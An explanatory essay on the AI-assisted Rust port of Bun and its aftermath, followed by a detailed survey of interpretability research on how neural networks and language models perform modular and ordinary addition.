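With strict tests, even a model that is usually wrong ends up with mostly sound fixes, though it needs many attempts. Its accepted fixes are at least as likely to be sound as those of a much better model with loose tests. More attempts don't help with faults that the tests can't detect, because the loop stops as soon as a fix with such a fault passes. Even if 98% of accepted fixes were sound, about 200 of every 10,000 would be wrong.

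These numbers show why the finished program is poor evidence of how reliable Claude was at each step. They are not estimates for the port, because Bun's reviewers worked as an extra filter and real attempts are not independent. The numbers also fit Gergely's view that, before anyone copies Sumner's method, a project needs an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and a large budget for running the model.

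### What users and reviewers found

Within days of the merge, someone reported that one of the new functions could leave a reference to memory that was no longer valid, in code that Rust is supposed to guarantee is free of such errors. *Bun Rust Rewrite*, a summary from May 2026, adds that the problem appeared only when the function was used in certain ways.

Rust's guarantee also has exceptions, because programmers can mark a block of code as `unsafe` to allow operations that the compiler can't check. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which a model wrote, counted 13,365 of these blocks a week after the merge and concluded that most could be removed. By July, about 4% of the Rust code was in `unsafe` blocks. Sumner says that over three quarters of the blocks are a single line, such as a call to a library written in C. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Tero Piirainen, a developer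 who had moved all his work to Bun, takes the number of `unsafe` blocks as a sign that the port failed to deliver the memory safety that was its purpose. He also suspects that Anthropic wanted an advertisement for Claude.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Prisma, a customer that hosts applications and had been running into memory leaks in the Zig version. In one test, a program read the same stored file repeatedly with about a gigabyte of memory available. The Zig version passed 900 megabytes after roughly 96 reads, and in a longer run its memory use grew until the system stopped it. The Rust version made 4,096 reads and peaked at about 118 megabytes. Prisma also found that database connections no longer got stuck after it paused and restarted a machine. It claims only that this particular failure went away.

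Prisma compared two complete versions of Bun, so its results don't separate the effect of changing the language from that of any other repairs. One of Sumner's examples comes closer to separating them. Bun used to leak about 3 megabytes each time it packaged a project, and after 2,000 rounds the Zig version was using 6,745 megabytes and the Rust version 609. The team had tried to fix the leak in Zig but wasn't confident enough in the result to merge it, partly because Zig has no automatic clean-up. Kelley gives Rust less credit for the port's small speed gain, because Zig had long offered the optimisation that Sumner says produced it.

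Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June. Sumner says that hardly anyone noticed. In July the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found independent signs of the switch. He found the names of 563 Rust source files in the program and got it to report its Bun version as 1.4.0, which was not yet a stable release.

The 11 days cover only part of the work. The stable release came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge and after several missed dates. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 proposed changes from Bun's automated account awaiting a decision on 9 July, and 2,475 on 27 July. Sumner's figure of $165,000 is the list price of the model's work before the merge. Lockwood notes that it seems to leave out the test servers, and it also excludes all later work by Anthropic's staff and models. He suggests a total near $800,000, based on a hypothetical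 cost of $10,000 a day.

Bun aims to replace Node.js, an older tool, and the August release ran 1,517 more of Node.js's tests than the previous major version did. It also fixed over 2,900 issues, according to *Bun 1.4* by Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026). *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) describes an October release that fixed 166 more. These totals don't show how many of the faults came from the port, because Bun had many other faults and was adding features at the same time.

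Overall the port seems to have worked, with a long tail of repairs. Kelley admits that he hadn't thought the technology could do it.

### The loop and the step inside it

Most of what Sumner describes is ordinary software. A workflow reads a list of errors, picks one, sends it to a model along with the relevant file, saves the model's edit and runs the check again. A programmer could read and explain every instruction in that loop. The port also left a record of 6,502 commits (saved changes, each with a short description), and the test servers kept the results of every run. You could probably find the error that prompted a change to a particular line of Bun on 6 May.

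Even if you fully understood the loop, you wouldn't know how Claude got from the error to the new line, because at that step the loop just sends text to Claude and gets text back. A person could take Claude's place and the rest of the loop would run as before, only far more slowly.

In the case of the faulty pipe, the changed code doesn't state that the library closes the pipe later. Claude most likely knew that from training, and had to connect it to a variable newly named `pipe` and to the two points where the program would free its memory. Claude's written review explains this in a sensible order, but the review is also output and doesn't identify which internal parts retrieved each fact or combined them. Researchers would need an experiment like the one that studied how a model chose "rabbit" to end a line of verse, and nobody has published one for an edit like this.

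### Following a chain of variables

Researchers have studied one small ingredient of the step, which is working out what a name in a program refers to. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on programs that give each variable either a number or the value of another variable. A short program of this kind might be:

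```
a = 5
b = 2
c = a
d = b
e = c
```

To find the value of `e`, the model has to trace it to `c`, then to `a`, then to 5. The lines about `b` and `d` are a distraction. The chains in the study were up to four steps long. Ordinary computers handle this easily because they store each value at an address and look it up. A transformer has no such store built in, so it has to learn a substitute.

The model learned in three phases. At first it answered with random numbers. It then picked up a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program. Finally it developed a systematic method that tracks what each variable refers to as the computation passes from layer to layer.

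A simple method would be to follow one link per layer. An attention head at the final `e` could find the line `e = c` and retrieve the name `c`. A head in the next layer could use that name to find `c = a`, and a later one could find `a = 5`. Each search depends on the result of the last, so the heads would have to be in successive layers. (This is an illustration, and the trained model's method may differ in its details.) The small sparse model that tracked the type of `current` seems to do something similar with two heads.

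The middle phase shows that a model's correct answers can be misleading. A crude version of the shortcut always gives the first number in the program. In the example, it answers 5 for both `e` and `d`, but is right only about `e`. A tester who happened to ask only about `a`, `c` and `e` would find no mistakes. The distracting chains make this less likely, much as a wider set of tests might have caught Bun's limit on file names. But the only sure way to know that the model no longer uses the shortcut is to examine its internal computation.

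Even the systematic method is far from what the port required. The average file in the Zig version had about 370 lines, and a name in one file often refers to something in another. Real programs also change the values of variables as they run. The pipe fault depends on timing, which a chain of assignments doesn't capture. Wu and colleagues trained their model for this one task, but Claude learned from a huge range of text and code, so it may use the same method, several methods at once, or a method nobody has thought to look for.

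Bun's public record could help researchers learn more about how a model finds faults in code, because it contains thousands of real edits, many with a description of the error that prompted them. Claude's parameters are private, but researchers could give an open model the same code and see which faults it finds. If it found the double clean-up of the pipe, they could look for an internal signal representing that the library acts later, and change it to represent that the library acts at once. A model that relied on the signal should then flag the code for a different reason, or stop flagging it.

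## A small network that does modular addition

Researchers have come closest to explaining a whole network with a small one that does modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so on a clock 10 + 3 = 1. To add modulo $p$, you add two whole numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by $p$, so the answer is always a whole number from 0 to $p-1$.

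Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add numbers modulo $p=113$. The prompt is three tokens, $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and the model scores each of the 113 possible answers. Each number starts as an arbitrary symbol with a random embedding, so the model has no initial information that 5 comes after 4.

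### Memorising first and generalising much later

There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained the model on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. It had memorised the training questions after about 1,400 passes through them, but it did badly on the test questions for thousands more. At around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the test questions rose to nearly 100%.

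Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in a two-layer transformer. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), some researchers then suspected that it happened only in transformers, until others found it in different kinds of network.

The model keeps changing after memorising, even though it has almost no error left to reduce. The reason seems to be weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. A parameter stays large only if its size helps lower the error. Memorising thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than a general method does, so weight decay favours the general method once both exist. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks in this study never grokked. When they had enough training data, the delay disappeared.

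*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes later work by Varma and colleagues, who treated grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. They used this account to predict a reverse effect, "ungrokking", which they then confirmed.

### Adding by rotation

The general method that Nanda and colleagues found turns numbers into angles. The number $a$ becomes the angle $2\pi ka/p$, where $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. With $k=1$, the numbers sit in order around a circle, as on a clock. With $k=2$, each step is twice as long, so counting from 0 to $p-1$ goes around the circle twice. Adding the angles for two numbers gives the angle for their sum modulo $p$, because a full turn leads back to the same point on the circle.

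The model doesn't store the angles themselves. Its embedding holds the sine and cosine of each angle, and school trigonometry gives the sine and cosine of the sum. Writing $w=2\pi k/p$:

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\,\cos wb+\cos wa\,\sin wb$$

These formulas need products of numbers that depend on $a$ and $b$. An attention head can supply some of them because it multiplies a value by an attention weight, and here both depend on the input. Two of the four heads do this, each for one frequency, and the neurons do more of the work. The model then scores each candidate answer $c$ by turning back through the angle for $c$ and checking how close it is to zero, where the cosine is largest. It adds up the results for a few frequencies:

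$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

(The real model gives each frequency its own weight, which this leaves out.)

If $p=7$, $a=5$ and $b=4$, the sum is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. With $k=1$, the angle for 5 is about 257° and the angle for 4 is about 206°. They add up to 463°, or 103° after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle for 2. The table gives the scores for three frequencies.

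| Candidate $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Every frequency gives the correct answer its highest possible score, 1. The frequencies disagree about the wrong answers, so those scores mostly cancel.

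With $k=1$ alone, the correct answer, 2, would still have the highest score, but only 1 against 0.62 for its neighbours 1 and 3. If you convert the scores to probabilities with a softmax, the answer 2 gets about 31% from one frequency and 85% from all three.

The problem is much worse with 113 numbers. At frequency 14, a candidate that is 8 away from the correct answer scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full turn of 113. At frequency 35, the same candidate scores −0.99. The model in the study used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these are weighted equally, the candidate scores about 1.4 in total and the correct answer scores 5.

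In the small example, the wrong answers all score exactly −0.5 because 1, 2 and 3 are the only distinct frequencies when $p=7$, and the example uses all of them. When $p=113$ there are 56 distinct frequencies. Using only five of them gives the wrong answers uneven scores, but the right answer still scores highest.

### The evidence

The embeddings were random at the start of training. By the end, almost all their strength was in waves at 6 of the 56 frequencies, and later parts of the model made significant use of five of those. That would be a strange coincidence if the model's method didn't involve waves.

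Nanda and colleagues then found that the table of weights connecting the neurons to the 113 scores reduces almost entirely to ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The sine or cosine of $w(a+b)$ explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the neurons' activity along these directions. About 85% of the neurons individually followed a simple formula made of waves of a single frequency.

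The ablations are more convincing because they change the model. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the error much larger. Keeping only those five reduced the error by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. Deleting the ten directions from the neurons' output made the model do worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability. Replacing the activations of 433 neurons with values from the formulas raised the error by only 3% and didn't change accuracy.

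They also tracked how the mechanism formed. At each stage of training, they measured how well the model did with only the five frequencies it ended up using, and how well it did on the training questions without those frequencies.

| Passes through the data | Error on unseen questions | Using only the five frequencies | Training questions, without the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Error stays high | Error falls |
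| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Error starts to fall | Error rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Error keeps falling | Error levels off |

In the middle period, the model gradually develops the general method, although its test score barely improves. Its answers to the training questions depend more and more on the waves, and the waves alone give increasingly accurate answers to unseen questions. The test score jumps only when weight decay removes what the model had memorised, which had been interfering.

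These measurements do not predict the jump, because Nanda and colleagues needed the finished model to learn which frequencies to track. They say they have no general way to tell in advance when the jump will come. Four more models, which differed only in their random starting values, learned the same method with three or four frequencies each, but the set of frequencies varied from model to model.

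### The clock and the pizza

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar transformers on addition modulo 59. They used the name "Clock" for the method described above. Some of their networks had fixed attention, which gives every token the same weight whatever the input, so attention could no longer multiply. These networks still learned to add, apparently in another way.

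The other method, which the team called the Pizza, uses the point halfway between two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, draw a line between 10 and 2. Its midpoint is on the vertical line through 12 and 6. So is the midpoint of 11 and 1, and of 8 and 4. All these pairs add up to 12. Pairs with a different sum usually have their midpoints on a different line through the centre, so a network can find the sum by finding the line. (The lines cut the disc into slices.) In symbols, the midpoint is

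$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The part in brackets gives the direction of the line. The factor in front can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre. For 10 and 2, for example, the direction points to 6, but the midpoint is on the side of 12. The network therefore has to ignore the sign, and taking an absolute value is easy for neurons that clip negative numbers to zero. The resulting score for each frequency is approximately

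$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. In the example with $p=7$, a Clock with three frequencies gives the correct answer 3 points for both 5 + 4 and 1 + 1. A Pizza gives it 3 points for 1 + 1 but only about 1.75 for 5 + 4.

The method fails for numbers opposite each other on the clock, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. For example, 3 and 9 have the same midpoint as 12 and 6, but a different sum. Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing all but one of the circles from a fixed-attention network. Its accuracy fell to 33%, and at certain distances between $a$ and $b$ every answer was wrong. With three circles, accuracy rose to 91%, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer on another. On a single circle, the Pizza formula explained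 about 99% of the variation in this network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the normal attention the networks kept. Over a narrow range, the networks switched from Pizza-like to Clock-like behaviour, and some seemed to combine the two. There may be other methods too. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for arranging numbers on circles, and at most 12% of deeper ones did. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, which the team left for later study.

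### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the methods tiny networks learn for modular addition are versions of a single algorithm. If networks this small learned unrelated methods from the same data, an explanation of one language model might be of little use in understanding the next.

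They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose you want a number below 91 and know that it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Several numbers fit each fact, but only 10 fits both.

Each frequency in the networks narrows down the answer in a similar but fuzzier way. At frequency 14 with $p=113$, numbers 8 apart are almost indistinguishable, so neurons of that frequency pick out a group of numbers spaced 8 apart, such as 2, 10, 18 and a few more on either side. Neurons of frequency 35 pick out a different group. With enough frequencies, only the correct answer is in every group.

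McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of frequencies proportional to $\log p$ is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the others, even if the frequencies are random. When they trained networks for many values of $p$, the number of frequencies grew roughly in proportion to $\log p$, whether the networks had normal attention, fixed attention or no attention. When $p$ was 66, the networks also tended to use frequencies that divide 66, for which the theorem's method works exactly.

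That is good evidence of a shared plan, but the plan is general enough that the Clock and the Pizza could be different ways of carrying it out. McCracken and colleagues accept this and compare it to programmers writing the same search algorithm with different data structures. The difference still matters for working out which questions a network handles poorly, since only the Pizza should do worse on opposite pairs.

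*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) makes the bolder claim that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, "does not occur naturally in practice". The team downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' own Clock networks and found that the inputs to its neurons formed a filled disc, as the Pizza predicts, rather than the ring predicted by the Clock. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly the same result, with both normal and fixed attention.

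They are probably right that the networks combine $a$ and $b$ in much the same way at that stage. But this similarity doesn't explain a difference in behaviour that Zhong and colleagues measured. A Clock network reduced to one circle did no worse on opposite pairs.

Little of this affects the evidence for the frequencies themselves, because everyone in the dispute agrees that these networks use waves. They disagree about how a network gets from two separate angles to the angle of their sum. McCracken and colleagues say that Nanda's team did not explain one part of this step, how ordinary neurons compute the products in the formulas.

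### What researchers can do with a network this small

Researchers can check an explanation of the small network on every possible input, replace most of its neurons with their own formulas to see whether it still works, and retrain it hundreds of times to see which details are accidental. Nobody can yet do all this for a large language model, because there are too many possible prompts to test, even short ones, and many mechanisms contribute to one answer. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe the outputs of such models as the work of parallel mechanisms that vary in reliability, with several combinations that may each be enough for a task.

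*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied why a particular neuron ends up with a particular frequency, using a simpler network, without attention, trained on addition modulo 23. Each of its 512 neurons starts with a random mixture of all 11 frequencies. The frequency that is strongest at the start and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows fastest, until it is the only one left. A single neuron then gives a noisy signal, but neurons of the same frequency have their waves shifted by evenly spread amounts, so most of the noise cancels when the network adds them up. The paper's proofs cover a simplified version of the network. Eight months later, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) still described the question of why training on this data should lead to waves at all as not fully answered.

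The researchers' knowledge of relevant mathematics also helped. Earlier work on modular *multiplication* had found all frequencies in use and no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) looks for waves after reordering the numbers. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3. For example, $3^2 = 9$ leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, and $3^4 = 81$ leaves remainder 4. To multiply two of these numbers, you add their exponents modulo 6. A wave that is regular when the numbers are ordered by exponent looks irregular when they are listed as 1, 2, 3 and so on.

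For a large model, nobody knows beforehand which arrangement will make the computation look simple. Waves may not be enough even for ordinary sums. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found that the most wave-like directions they identified accounted for 84% of the effect of changing a number inside Llama3.1-8B, but only 23% in the newer Gemma4-12B.

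## How language models add ordinary numbers

The small network in the last section learned only one kind of sum. A language model learns addition from whatever numbers appear in its training text, and it uses the same parameters to write verse and close brackets. Its sums don't wrap around, so it has to distinguish 95 from 195. Even so, researchers have found periodic representations of numbers in several language models, and they can explain fairly well how a few of those models add small numbers. They disagree about whether to call the method an algorithm.

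### 36 + 59 in Claude

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph for this sum and found two parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which activates a feature for a sum ending in 5.

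Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. The estimate was 3 too low, but any estimate less than 5 away from the correct sum would have led to the same answer. Children learn at school to add 6 and 9 to get 15, then carry the 1 to the tens. The model doesn't need a separate step for the carry because its estimate uses the whole of both numbers. When someone asks how it got 95, however, it describes the school method.

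The "6 plus 9" feature is like one entry in a memorised addition table. Only 55 pairs of last digits are possible if order doesn't matter, so a model could plausibly store all their sums. To see what each feature responds to, the team measured its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When plotted, a feature for a pair of last digits appears as a grid of dots spaced ten apart, and a feature for a rough sum appears as a diagonal band.

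### The same feature without a plus sign

The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in text that contains no written sum. One example is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959, which gives 1995 for volume 36. The feature is active as the model predicts the year. The graph for this citation contains five features that also appear in plain sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

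In an old table of astronomical observations, the feature helps the model predict when an observation ended. The earlier observations lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one started at minute 6, so the model predicts minute 45.

To test the journal example, the team replaced the model's "6 plus 9" feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the last digit came from 9 + 9 = 18. This is good evidence that the model uses the same piece of arithmetic in citations and in plain sums. The team doesn't know how the model detects that a citation requires addition, or how it selects the numbers to add.

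A sum is sometimes only one step in a longer calculation, as in the line of code `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, which the model correctly completes with 27. In the graph, features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9 straight away. Other features represent the type of expression, and when they indicate that more steps remain, later features use the 9 to reach 27. The evidence for this is a graph that the team calls suggestive, so it is weaker than the evidence from the swap in the journal example.

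### Numbers as waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked at how models represent numbers. They searched for periodic features, whose values repeat each time a number goes up by a fixed amount, called the period. A feature with period 10 has the same value for 5, 15 and 95, so it carries information about the last digit. A feature with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. A feature with a period of several hundred changes slowly as you count, so it is useful for judging a number's rough size.

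Researchers gave GPT-2 XL extra training on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93" until it answered 99.7% of unseen ones correctly, then read off its best guess after each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the guess was usually wrong but often within 10 of the answer, so the model seems to find the answer's rough size first. To test this, they removed either the components with long periods or those with short periods (about 10 or less) from the output of the MLPs, the attention heads, or both.

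| Removed from | Accuracy without long periods | Accuracy without short periods |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Removing the long periods from the MLPs tended to make the model wrong by 10, 50 or 100, which leaves the last digit right. When the short periods were removed from attention, the errors were less than 6, so the size was about right but the last digit was wrong. Research on Claude, using a different method, found a similar split between estimating the size of the answer and computing its last digit.

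Models seem to learn the short periods from ordinary text. The number embeddings of several pre-trained models already contain strong waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The smallest GPT-2 model, trained from scratch only on sums, reached 54% accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues gave it number embeddings from a pre-trained model and held them fixed, it reached 100% in each of five attempts.

### The helix

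Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined these waves into a single description of a number. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, add two numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, a model represents a number by its position along a straight line and around four circles. Counting up completes a turn of the four circles every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps respectively. A line and one circle would make an ordinary helix, the shape of a spring, so they call the version with four circles a generalised helix.

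In symbols, the residual stream at the number $a$ is approximately

$$h_a\approx C\,B(a),\qquad B(a)=\left(a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right)$$

where the periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. $B(a)$ contains only nine numbers, and $C$ is a table of weights that turns them into the 4,096 numbers of GPT-J's residual stream. The researchers fitted $C$ to the model's activations.

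A model can add on such circles by adding angles, as the modular network does. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Their sum is 540°, or 180° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their sum, 342°, is the position of 95.

Suppose the model then scores each candidate $c$ as that network does, adding $\cos(2\pi(95-c)/T)$ over the four periods with equal weight.

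| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **95** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **4.00** |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 90 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2.00 |

The model can easily rule out 94, the number next to the correct answer, 95. The hardest number to rule out is 85, because only the circle with period 100 distinguishes it from 95, and the difference there is small. A model that adds this way should therefore be off by exactly 10 more often than by 1.

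Zhou and colleagues found that 93% of GPT-J's addition errors were multiples of 10, as were all the errors they collected from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is weak evidence about how the two closed models add, because someone who uses the school method and forgets a carry is also wrong by exactly 10.

Kantamneni and Tegmark had better evidence for the open models. They ran a model on one sum, changed the first number, and patched the residual stream at that number. Patching in the whole original stream raised the original answer's score by 8.34 at the best layer. Patching in just the nine-number helix raised it by 7.21, about 86% as much. A smooth curve with nine terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no real effect, so having nine adjustable terms doesn't alone explain the helix's result.

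The researchers traced the helix through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. The researchers suspect that the model builds the sum's helix with the trigonometric identities described in the last section, but they couldn't isolate that step. The helix for the sum also had less effect on the answer in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

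### A bag of narrow rules

Individual neurons look much less elegant than a helix. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined a neuron in Llama3-8B that is most active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. It slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of the correct answer, 158, but also the scores of wrong answers such as 157 and 159.

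"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" argues that the model adds numbers by combining many rules, each of which applies to a large class of problems and adds a little support for certain answers. One neuron may be active when the first number is even, another when the answer has a particular remainder when divided by some number, and another when the two numbers are equal. The model produces the right answer because that answer gets the most support. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics", meaning that the rules have no particular order.

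To find the rules, they patched one neuron at a time and ranked the neurons by how much the answer changed. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to do the arithmetic in the later half of the model. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the problems that activated it most strongly overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the rule should cover. They could classify 91% of the 3,200 neurons selected for each operation.

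Researchers also tested whether the rules matter by switching off the neurons behind them. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29% on the problems it covered, from a starting accuracy of about 95%, and by less on other problems. One rule is rarely essential because others support the same answer. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers switched off neurons from several of the rules that applied to a problem than when they switched off the same number of neurons from other rules.

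The rules seem to be present from early in training. In training snapshots of Pythia-6.9B, neurons that still followed the same rule at the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' total contribution. The team found no sign that the model first used a different method to add numbers.

A neuron can pass the 60% threshold and still behave unpredictably on many of the problems that its rule covers. The researchers chose the types of rule by looking at activity patterns, and they acknowledge that people may see the patterns that seem natural to them.

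### Six months after August

The most detailed account of addition in an ordinary language model comes from a study of calendar questions. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 to 8, the number of August, to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. Earlier studies had found that models arrange the months in a circle, and the days of the week in another, so a model might instead have answered by moving halfway around the circle of months.

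The model's mistakes are consistent with this. The table shows its accuracy by how many times the ordinary sum passes the end of the cycle.

| Question | Not past the end | Once | Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68% | 31% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 88% | 25% |
| Hours (24-hour clock) | 100% | 81% | 18% |

A model that added months only by rotating around a circle should compute four months after November as easily as four months after January, because both require the same rotation.

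To see where the model combines the two numbers, the team searched the residual stream for a few directions that carry only one part of the question, such as the starting month. They trained the search to find directions that change the answer correctly when patched, or copied, from one question into another. For example, patching the month from a question about October into "two months after April" should make the model answer December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, patching either the starting point or the number of steps changed the answer as expected in at least 93% of tests for months, weekdays and hours. Just after that MLP, the success rate for patching the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and the team could patch the answer instead.

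The circle of months is easy to find at the word "August". But at the last token, where the model combines the numbers, the team couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already done the addition.

If the model really computes 14, its internal state in layer 18 should be interchangeable with the state for a plain sum. The team tested this in both directions:

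- **From sums to the calendar.** They patched the result of `6+8=` into questions about months, which should produce February whatever the question. It worked about as often as the model answers comparable questions correctly on its own. For all three kinds of question, the success rate was at least 40%.
- **From the calendar to sums.** They patched the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, which should produce 14. With months, the expected number came out more than 60% of the time, and the model never answered with a month. It also kept 9 and 21 apart, although both stand for September.

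The second figure includes some cases where the model answered 114 instead of 14. The team suggests that the model doesn't represent hundreds when it answers calendar questions, because those sums are always small. The unrelated sum may then supply the hundred.

This kind of patching also showed that Llama can compute the correct sum even when it names the wrong month. For example, it gets the wrong answer when asked which month is twenty months after October. The answer is June, and the ordinary sum is 10 + 20 = 30. Patching the model's internal state from this question into a plain sum makes it answer 30. Across all the months questions that Llama got wrong, patching produced the correct sum 63% of the time. So the model often adds correctly and then fails to turn the sum into a month. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how it makes that conversion.

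These results are unlikely to be a product of the search for directions, which can find ones that the model doesn't normally use because it trains them to have an effect. The team ran a separate search for each kind of question, and none of the searches involved moving a result from one kind to another.

### The 28 neurons

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write the sum. They measured how much of each neuron's output lies along the directions that carry the answer to a plain sum, and 28 neurons stood out, about 0.2% of the MLP's neurons. Using the same test, they found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these were among the 28, except for one neuron for hours.

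The next table shows what happened when the team switched off either these neurons or all the others in that MLP. It covers calendar questions of up to one full cycle of steps.

| Task | Normal | With only the 28 in that MLP | Without the 28 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Plain addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

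The rest of the model was still working in every column, so 28 neurons can't do addition alone. They account for most of one MLP's contribution at the step where the model brings the numbers together. The model also does better than chance without them, so other parts must help.

The neurons fall into six groups, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These periods suit decimal numbers rather than the 7-day week or the 12-month year. One neuron with period 10 behaves the same way on "seven hours after 06:00", "seven months after June" and "seventeen hours after 16:00".

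Llama's neurons are well suited to combining two numbers because each one multiplies two readings of the residual stream $x$:

$$\text{activation}=\text{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\times(u\cdot x)$$

Here $g$ and $u$ are two lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth curve that keeps large positive numbers and pushes large negative ones towards zero. In questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading that depends mainly on the starting time and another that depends mainly on the number of hours to add. The small modular network also needed such products, but its neurons had no built-in way to multiply.

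For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the neurons with period 5 add up to an arrow that points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The outputs of the groups with periods 2, 10 and 20 also add up to arrows that point to the correct remainders on their own circles.

The group with period 2 contains one neuron for odd sums and one for even sums. When the team switched off only these two neurons, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers, which are odd when the correct one is even. Short periods therefore help the correct answer stand out from the others, as the extra frequencies do in the modular network.

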